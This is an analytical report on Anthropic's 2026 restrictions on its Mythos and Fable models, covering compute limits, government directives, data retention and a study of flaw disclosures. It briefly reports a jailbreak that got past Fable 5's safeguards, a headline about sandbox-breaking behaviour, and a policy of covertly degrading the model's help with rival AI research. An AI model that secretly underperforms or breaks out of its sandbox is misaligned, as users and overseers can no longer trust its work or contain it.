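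Later changes in access also followed changes in safeguards. On 1 July, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, which the US government had ordered it to suspend, and added a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak that prompted the order in over 99% of cases. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor. Anthropic says the safeguards remained as robust as before. If so, they had become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones. However, more lenient settings could also explain the fewer blocks, and the figures are Anthropic's own.

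### The shortage of computing capacity

The Financial Times reported that a wider release of Mythos Preview was waiting until Anthropic could serve the model reliably. A draft blog post that Anthropic accidentally made public before the April launch supports this. It described Mythos as very expensive to serve and, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, said that the model would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic wrote the draft before critics accused it of hiding a shortage, so the passage was not a response to them.

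Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity is undisputed. The Information reported that Claude had become available to customers less of the time as demand outgrew the company's servers. On 20 April Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that growth had hurt reliability and performance for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the cause at a developer conference on 6 May. The company had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). At that rate demand triples in a quarter, whereas the planned rate would have multiplied it by about 1.8. By the end of March, demand was therefore roughly 70% higher than planned.

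Amodei acknowledged "difficulties with compute" but denied that a lack of resources was the reason for restricting Mythos Preview. Both statements can be true. Suppose Anthropic would release the model only when it had adequate safeguards and enough chips. The release date would then depend on whichever took longer to get ready.

Anthropic released Fable 5 after 63 days. If the safeguards took 63 days to prepare and the chips took 45 to obtain, the shortage made no difference and Amodei was right. If those times were reversed, the shortage added 18 days. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, so proof of a shortage would not refute the safety explanation. It would show at most that fear of misuse did not account for the whole delay.

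The computing deals Anthropic announced around this time give some idea of when the chips arrived. The table gives each deal's size in electrical power, the usual measure for data centres. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the details of the SpaceX deal. Anthropic (2026) announced the agreement with Google and Broadcom the day before it unveiled Mythos Preview.

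| Supplier | Announced (2026) | Size | When the capacity was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | 6 April | "Multiple gigawatts" | From 2027 |
| Amazon | 20 April | Up to 5 GW | Some by the end of June; nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| SpaceX | Early May | Over 300 MW, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips | Within the month |

eWeek's *Anthropic Taps Google and Broadcom for Largest AI Infrastructure Push Yet* puts the Google and Broadcom deal at 3.5 GW, a figure that CNBC took from a Broadcom disclosure. Anthropic later put it at 5 GW. At either size, the deal could not have helped in June. The SpaceX capacity was due within weeks of the Fable 5 launch, so it could have helped. But Anthropic said that this capacity would directly benefit Pro and Max subscribers, and on the day of the announcement it doubled their five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool. It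 did not mention holding any of the capacity for a new model.

Anthropic was still short of chips when it launched Fable 5. According to the launch post, subscriptions would include the model only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay for each use until the company had enough capacity. Businesses and developers who already paid by usage got full access immediately. Anthropic could therefore make the model generally available despite the shortage, as long as it rationed use by price.

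Anthropic could have rationed Mythos Preview in the same way in April, by selling it to the public at a high price with a cap on use. It did not, which is evidence against the shortage being the main reason for the restriction. Capacity could still have been a lesser reason. The price of a comparable model fell by 60% between April and June, and if running costs fell as well, Anthropic had met the condition in its leaked draft by the time it released Fable 5.

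Project Glasswing may have grown slowly for reasons other than a lack of chips, such as the White House's objections to expansion. Quartz (2026) reports that a small group of users gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic traced the breach to a supplier's systems and said it did not spread beyond them. The breach would have given Anthropic reason to admit new partners slowly even if it had enough chips.

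Computing capacity has little to do with the restrictions that remained after June. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 use the same underlying model and reportedly have the same price, so a request to either costs Anthropic about the same to serve. A developer that only wanted to save computing capacity would limit the number of requests rather than block exploit writing in particular.

### Distillation, enterprise contracts and rivals

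TechCrunch set out the commercial explanation on 9 April, two days after the launch. Limited access makes it harder for rivals to distil a model and makes contracts with large enterprises more valuable, because the customer gets something others can't buy.

A developer that fears distillation has reason to restrict all of a model's useful skills, since a rival would want to copy its programming and reasoning as well as its hacking. The complete restriction in April fits this motive, but the narrower one that replaced it does not fit well, because from June anyone could put ordinary questions to Fable 5 and collect the answers. Anthropic relied instead on a classifier that checks requests for signs of distillation and sends suspicious ones to the weaker Opus 4.8. Either the company had come to trust this protection, or distillation had never been its main reason for withholding the model.

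Anthropic described distillation as a safety problem because companies in authoritarian countries could release copies without the original's safeguards. Distillation is also a business problem. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, writes in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars developing models that mostly Chinese open-source developers then copy and offer for free. Even an AI company that did not care about safety would have wanted the classifier to protect its business.

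The value of exclusive contracts is harder to test because the contracts are private. The partners had exclusive access to the model's general abilities for nine weeks, or somewhat longer if they began before the announcement. When that period ended, Anthropic also cut the price they paid. A company that was mainly selling exclusivity would have kept it longer, unless competitors had already made it worthless.

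OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 to the public in April, and its underlying hacking ability was close to that of the original Mythos Preview in British government tests published on 30 April. Anthropic released Fable 5 40 days after those results. Competition may have hastened the release, since each week of delay gave customers more time to settle on OpenAI. But it does not explain why Anthropic kept blocking cyber requests. OpenAI's public version also blocked exploit writing, so no American rival was selling the public the skill that Anthropic withheld.

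Competition had a clearer effect in July. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for each use, but instead made the model a permanent part of its Max and Team Premium plans from 20 July. Willison (2026) argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from the Chinese model Kimi K3, had made the original plan untenable. Few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model.

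The shortage still limited what Anthropic offered. The Decoder reported that subscribers could use only half of their allowance on Fable 5, and that the allowance shrank by a third on the same day. Customers on the cheaper Pro plan got a single $100 credit and then had to pay for what they used. Anthropic thus made concessions to competition on who could afford the model, but kept its cyber classifiers in place.

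### Whether the public stayed a version behind

In the TechCrunch article, the software engineer David Crawshaw predicted that the public would stay a version behind, because large enterprises would have moved on to a newer model by the time ordinary customers could use Mythos. The table compares this prediction with Anthropic's releases up to December 2026. The last column covers only requests that the safeguards flagged as dangerous cyber work.

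| From (2026) | Approved users | Public, for most work | Public, for flagged cyber requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | An Opus model |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 |

Crawshaw's claim was true of general work for only the first nine weeks. Each time Anthropic upgraded Mythos, it released a public version on the same day. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic reported scores of 74.6% for the public version and 75.3% for the restricted one.

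Favoured customers can still get a small lead before a launch. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran Mythos 5.2 on its code before Anthropic announced the model, and said it found flaws at roughly twice the rate of version 5.1. Such early testing is normal in the software industry, and gives customers a much smaller advantage than Crawshaw expected.

For cyber work, the public fell further behind than he predicted. In June, blocked cyber requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. In November they still went to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had since released Opus 5 and 5.5. Blocked biology requests went to Opus 5 by then. A member of the public who asked for a penetration test therefore got help from the same model as in June, while approved users had received two upgrades.

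This gap is due more to what Anthropic permits than to the age of the model. Anthropic tested how many previously published flaws several models could find again. Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%, while Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic rates Mythos 5.2 as roughly on par with Opus 5.5 in its other cyber tests. But Mythos 5.2 leads by nearly nine points on the only other cyber test in Anthropic's published comparison, which is hard to reconcile with that rating. Either way, an ordinary customer may already be paying for a model with much of the necessary skill and lack only Anthropic's approval to use it.

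Crawshaw's suspicion that large contracts would decide who gets the best tools has held up better than his timetable. Help Net Security reports that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can scan code with Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without passing the verification programme. One safety reason for waiving the check is that these customers cannot direct the model themselves. But a small firm without an Enterprise plan must go through verification to use the same model for defence.

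OpenAI followed a similar pattern with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. At both companies, the public soon had models that matched those of favoured customers in general ability but remained weaker at cyber tasks. Either safety restrictions or commercial versioning aimed at professional security teams would produce this outcome.

### Limits on building rival AI models

Anthropic placed another limit on Fable 5, unrelated to hacking, and at first hid it from users. It disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would give deliberately weaker help with building frontier AI models. Its examples, which Stratechery quotes, include systems for training a model across many machines and AI chip design.

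Users saw a notice when another model answered their cyber or biology requests. Here Fable 5 would answer as usual, but Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness. It could do this by changing the model's instructions, steering its internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's main reason for the limit was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards. It added that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit would stop the people most willing to break those terms. Hiding the limit makes some sense as a security measure, because someone who sees every block can rephrase the request until it passes. But an honest engineer who received a poor answer could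 not tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had interfered.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers objected to the policy within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Willison (2026) objected to a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals.

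Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, identified the weakest point in Anthropic's reasoning: the company kept using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. If the danger is that AI as a whole advances too quickly, the leading developer should restrict itself first. Anthropic's policy makes sense as a safety measure only if progress at Anthropic is less dangerous than the same progress elsewhere, which the company may believe but a rival has no reason to accept.

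On 10 June, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and ended the secrecy, but it kept the limit. It would now tell users when it sent their flagged requests to Opus 4.8. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company now also cited national security, saying it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips and so erode an American advantage. This concern fits the chip design example, but it does not explain why the limit also applied to American researchers.

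Thompson thinks Anthropic is sincere and finds that more troubling than cynicism. In his view, its leaders believe that only they take the danger of advanced AI seriously enough, and so conclude that nobody else should build such models. He says each safety decision also helps the business, which he calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". If he is right, there may be no clear answer to whether Anthropic acted from caution or self-interest, because its staff see the company's success as part of making AI safe.

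The limit is poor evidence of either a safety or a commercial motive, because the organisations it affects are both the ones whose progress Anthropic fears and the ones that compete with it. Anthropic also gave up almost no sales, since the limit affected so few requests. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic ever exempted a competitor with strong safeguards, or accepted the same limit on its own use of the model. In the launch post, it promised trusted access for security and biology, but not for AI developers.

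### Thirty days of customer data

Anthropic also began keeping data for 30 days from every customer who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, directly or through a cloud provider. Consumer subscriptions already allowed some retention, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes, but many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic stored nothing. The company said it needed the records to detect new jailbreaks, as well as attacks spread over many requests that are each harmless alone. It promised to log all employee access to the data and not to train models on it.

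The safety reason is sound, because a classifier that examines one request at a time can miss a customer who asks for the parts of an attack on different days. The rule also deterred paying customers, so it is better evidence of a safety motive than a measure buyers would welcome.

Thompson suspects a commercial benefit. Records of how people use a model help improve it, and Anthropic had arranged no outside safeguard, such as storing the data with a third party, to guarantee that it would keep its promise. He expects the company to start training on the data eventually, unless it loses many customers over the policy.

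Customers pushed back. In September Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. The system automatically checks requests and answers while they stay in storage the customer controls. Anthropic keeps the safety function but gives up most of the data, which a company that mainly wanted training material would have resisted. So far, the evidence goes against Thompson's prediction.

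The transition reflects less well on Anthropic. According to its product page for Fable 5.2, published in November, eligible customers can use the model with no retention until the new system is available, and start the monitoring later. In June the company had required retention for all traffic. It then relaxed this safety measure to meet the wishes of some business customers before the replacement was ready, although classifiers still examine their requests.

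### Revenue given up and gained

Anthropic gave up some sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the market, but nobody outside the company can say how much. The figures below give a sense of scale, though none comes from published, audited accounts. Run-rate or annualised revenue projects a company's recent sales over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than actual revenue over the past twelve months.

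| Measure | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue | About $9 billion | End of 2025 | Anthropic |
| Annualised sales | $19 billion | End of February 2026 | The Information |
| Run-rate revenue | $30 billion | April 2026 | Anthropic, via eWeek |
| Valuation | $380 billion | February 2026 | RTÉ |
| Valuation | $965 billion | June 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

At $30 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue over nine weeks is about $5.2 billion. If a general release of Mythos Preview would have raised sales by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, Anthropic gave up about $260 million, not counting the free credits for Glasswing participants.

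The shortage of chips reduces the revenue Anthropic lost by restricting Mythos Preview. If every chip was already in use, Anthropic could have sold the model to the public only by serving less of something else, so the extra revenue might have been close to zero. This makes the restriction a less costly signal of concern for safety than it would be from a company with idle chips, which would lose revenue by turning customers away.

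Subscriptions make the problem worse. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated, according to Stratechery, that a $200 monthly plan could provide $8,000 worth of Claude usage at list prices. Anthropic's own costs are lower than list prices, but a heavy subscriber who switched to a more expensive model would still have cost the company more without paying more. Delaying the release may even have saved money on such plans. As of early December, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Pro plans still excluded Fable models from the ordinary allowance, and more expensive plans capped their use at half of the allowance.

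Anthropic may have gained reputation and investment to set against any loss. Its valuation rose about two and a half times between the funding round that RTÉ describes and June, and it filed confidentially to go public about a week before launching Fable 5. Investors would have welcomed both a reputation for caution and a model that the company had called too powerful to release.

Most of the revenue growth in the table came before the restriction, so it does not show that restricting the model benefited Anthropic financially. Anthropic announced the $30 billion figure on 6 April, the day before it unveiled Mythos Preview. Revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, largely through demand for models that anyone could buy. That growth could also explain much of the rise in the company's value, and the valuations do not show how much investors were willing to pay for the prospect of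 Mythos.

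## Restrictions imposed by the US government in 2026

Between late April and early July 2026, the US government delayed or limited access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The government had no product to sell, and both companies objected. Its restrictions are a useful comparison for those the companies chose themselves, because a feature that both share is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

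### The objection to 70 more users of Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic planned to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies and organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. On 29 April an official confirmed that the White House had told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

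The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Its unnamed sources gave a specific reason: officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without making the model less useful to the government. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that the AI adviser David Sacks was among the doubters. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive US government systems, already had access.

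The security concerns were vaguer. An official told the Journal that the administration was balancing innovation and security, and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* mentions both computing and security concerns. But the only specific worry in these reports is about the government's own supply. On that evidence, the White House acted largely as a big customer worried that new customers would slow down the service.

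Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Less than a week later, its chief executive acknowledged difficulties with computing capacity. On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 organisations, twice the number the White House had opposed. It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection or Anthropic had obtained more chips.

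### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security the same day. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a review. The director of the NSA would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with the government. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

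The review period comes before even a restricted release, so it can shorten the defenders' head start. In the earlier example with invented numbers, partners removed 42% of all flaws in six months. If attackers catch up on the same date with or without a review, a 30-day review leaves the partners five months, enough to remove 38%. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A 90-day review would have left three months and reduced the share of flaws removed to 27%, unless the government used its own access to repair software.

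The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and a seller interested only in revenue would not start with these customers.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department had relied on cooperation until 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

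Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern with White House officials, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Amazon invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers, so it stood to lose from a shutdown.

The directive's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown accepted, however, that the models' reported hacking ability gave some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use them.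 An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions had access, including many Fortune 500 companies, according to a source cited in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

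The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. According to DW, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the government still had influence over Mythos 5 after the controls ended. The company had restored the model only to approved US organisations and was still working with officials on access for its other partners.

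### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked but did not order OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

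OpenAI complied on 26 June, releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to only about 20 customers, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). O'Brien writes that the administration approved the customers, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company told the government which customers were taking part.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default". But it also gave its own reason for releasing the model in phases. It had rated Sol below its "Critical" level for hacking, but said that tests could not cover every way of using the model. It acknowledged a shortage of computing capacity only for a faster version that ran on Cerebras chips. It planned to offer that version to selected customers until it had more capacity.

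CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the models while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI was formally free to launch earlier, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reports that the public release began on 9 July.

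| Model | What the government did | Who had access meanwhile | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Objected to about 70 new users | About 50 existing organisations | About five weeks |
| Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign nationals | No customers | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Required a licence for foreign nationals | No customers until 26 June, then over 100 US organisations | 14 days without any customers |
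| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch | About 20 customers | 13 days |

### How the government's restrictions compare with the companies' own

The approved list for Mythos 5 contained many large companies, although the Commerce Department earned nothing from sales to them. A restriction unrelated to sales can therefore produce a partner list full of rich companies, which weakens one of the critics' arguments about Project Glasswing. The comparison is imperfect because the government seems to have started from organisations Anthropic had already vetted, and Anthropic may have suggested the names.

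Like Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos Preview without a written rule on hacking, the government had no published danger threshold. It acted in June before completing the classified tests that the executive order required. The lack of a threshold may reflect haste as much as a commercial motive.

Nationality mattered far more to officials than to the companies. The June list for Mythos 5 left out the foreign organisations that Anthropic had admitted weeks earlier. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the US had also complained about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A company would want foreign users whether it sought revenue or the widest repair of software. Limiting access by nationality makes more sense for a government worried about espionage or its lead over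 other countries.

### What the companies' objections show

Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Any company would object to losing a new product, so the objection alone is weak evidence of motive. Anthropic's reasons are more useful because other people could check some of them.

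Anthropic's main argument was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. O'Brien reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. His view supports Anthropic's, though he now works for an AI security company and so has some stake in the matter. If Anthropic and Stamos are right, a developer that cared only about safety would also have thought the order mistaken.

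Anthropic's conduct was open to criticism. Its first statement described the bypass only as a way to find and fix flaws, and the company added the exploit to its account 18 days later. The administration said the company had failed to take the concerns seriously. Anthropic also tightened the safeguards despite calling the bypass minor, and they then blocked harmless programming requests more often.

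A second argument was that defenders needed the models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that on 14 June more than a hundred security and technology executives, including some from Anthropic's competitor Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". This argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, whose safeguards already blocked most security work.

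OpenAI also said that the limits on GPT-5.6 kept tools from cyber defenders. The complaint may seem hypocritical, because both companies turn away defenders themselves. OpenAI's position is the more consistent of the two, because it objected to limits on a general model with safeguards, while its own scheme mainly restricted versions that refuse fewer requests.

The companies' response to their temporary exclusivity is better evidence. From 26 to 30 June, Anthropic could supply its best model to a select group while the public had no version of it, and could blame the government. A company selling exclusivity should want something close to this. Anthropic instead pressed officials to restore Fable 5 and admit more Mythos users, and OpenAI planned a general release within weeks. Exclusive contracts were therefore probably not either company's main aim in June. But the companies could have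 been impatient because they wanted mass-market sales as well as because they trusted their safeguards.

In Stratechery, Ben Thompson asks why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. He thinks Anthropic's leaders trust only themselves with advanced AI. That would explain how the company could be sincere about safety and still resist the government's restriction after imposing a stricter one itself.

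In its 12 June statement, however, Anthropic supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. This committed the company to little, because the law did not yet exist. Its promises on 30 June required more of it, including early access for government testers, staff to work with them and a "significant compute allocation". Anthropic also wanted the rules to apply equally to all frontier developers, which would be fairer but would also burden its rivals.

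### The government's own motives

Officials had reasons to dislike Anthropic before June. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that one court permanently blocked a key designation while an appeals court upheld another.

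This history could explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request. A simpler explanation is that Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the bypass, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6 and had been showing the White House what the model could do. The quick return of Anthropic's models also makes a plan to cripple the company less likely.

The government had interests as a user and perhaps as an investor. Trump had suggested that the government own a stake in leading AI companies, which would have given it a direct interest in their sales. In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Under the executive order, the NSA's director also decides which models count as dangerous enough for early government access, but an agency that would like to use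 a model for espionage has a conflict of interest in judging who else should have it.

### Who checks admissions in December 2026

No independent body is publicly known to check whom the companies admit to or reject from their restricted programmes. The executive order came closest to creating such a check by offering developers help in selecting trusted partners. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised its voluntary framework in August without publishing it. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says officials had previewed the document mainly to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still described it as unreleased.

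CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, could in principle provide independent scrutiny, but its main job is to test models. Its annual budget is $10 million. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, which concern model safety. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The published milestones do not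 mention which customers the companies admit. The government helps Anthropic review applications for the top tier of the company's verification programme, but it is not an independent check because it also uses Anthropic's models.

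## Measured effects on software security

Outsiders can track a software flaw through public records once the vendor discloses it. The CVE entry gives the date and the affected product, vendors' notices often name the finder, and two catalogues list the flaws that attackers have used. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) combines these records for 177,104 flaws to study the firms that received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The study also covers firms that did not get the model, unlike the companies' own accounts of their successes.

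### Firms with the model and firms without it

Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, counted 13 firms as having access: the eleven outside launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of them could join the programme later, whereas Western firms could from June. The study covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch.

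Counting only the 13 firms' disclosures before and after April would credit the model with everything else that changed that spring. Mosk therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. If disclosures tripled at firms with access and rose by half at firms without it, the estimated effect would be a doubling, because 3 divided by 1.5 is 2. The equation is:

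log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + β × Access_it + ε_it

N_it is the number of flaws in firm i's products that became public in month t. α_i is the firm's usual level, and δ_t accounts for anything that affected all firms in that month. Access_it is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it got the model and 0 otherwise, and ε_it is random variation. Adding 1 to N avoids taking the logarithm of zero in months without disclosures. The coefficient β measures how much faster disclosures grew at the firms with access.

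Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. For a firm that had averaged 29 disclosures a month, that is about 36 more a month, or roughly 470 more a month across all 13 firms.

This result depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model. Mosk found no reliable difference between their trends from October to February. The gap opened in March, when the partners were already using the model. When Mosk moved the launch date back a year as a test, the estimated effect was close to zero.

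Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that allow above-average damage, rose by about 150%. Disclosures also roughly doubled for flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, so the increase extended beyond the memory errors that AI models find most easily.

### Who found the flaws, and how quickly vendors fixed them

Before getting access to the model, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, compared with 32 a month afterwards. Mosk regards this increase as the most direct evidence that the model produced new discoveries. A change in how firms handled other people's reports would not easily explain it. The firms do not seem to have been clearing a backlog either, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

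But reports from outsiders also tripled, from 18 to 54 a month, and accounted for more of the rise than the flaws the firms found themselves. Some of these reports came from people who had the model, because Mosk counts a flaw that one partner finds in another's product as an outside report. Most of the growth came from people who were not credited with finding any flaws in 2024. The records do not list the tools they used, so publicly available AI models may have produced part of the increase.

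Mosk studied how quickly vendors fixed 658 flaws reported to them through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and records the date of each report. Vendors with access to the model were no slower than other vendors, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors also passed on fixes as quickly as before. However, both measures leave out flaws that nobody had yet fixed, where an overloaded repair team would cause the longest delays.

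Mosk also cannot observe whether users installed the patches. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and capable models make this easier. *The Day After Mythos*, a newsletter essay, describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview published patch notes and got eight working exploits within 12 hours. More patches therefore help people who install them promptly, but could expose people who do not once attackers have an equally capable model.

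### Where outside researchers went

Independent researchers earn bounties for finding flaws in large companies' software, and after April they had to compete with those companies' own AI searches. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024 and calculated the share of each person's work that year that was on Glasswing firms' code. Measuring that share a year before the follow-up began reduces the risk of mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of the model.

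Researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, relative to researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and were no less likely to report a flaw in a given month. The absolute numbers are small. For the 981 people who had worked mostly on Glasswing code, the fall amounts to about one flaw every two years. Mosk also found signs that their reports of flaws in that code were already declining before the launch.

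If established researchers did move, some of the benefit reached firms that Anthropic had left out. Mosk's main estimate would then also be slightly too low, because the researchers' reports would have raised the comparison firms' disclosures.

### Attacks on the newly disclosed flaws

A surge of disclosures could help attackers as well as defenders. For each flaw, Mosk checked whether the first public evidence of an attack came within 30, 60 or 90 days of publication, using only flaws that had been public for the whole period. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within 30 days. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in flaws already under attack when they became public.

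Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because the total number disclosed grew. For example, if the number of exploited flaws stays at 6 while the total rises from 400 to 1,200, the share falls from 1.5% to 0.5%.

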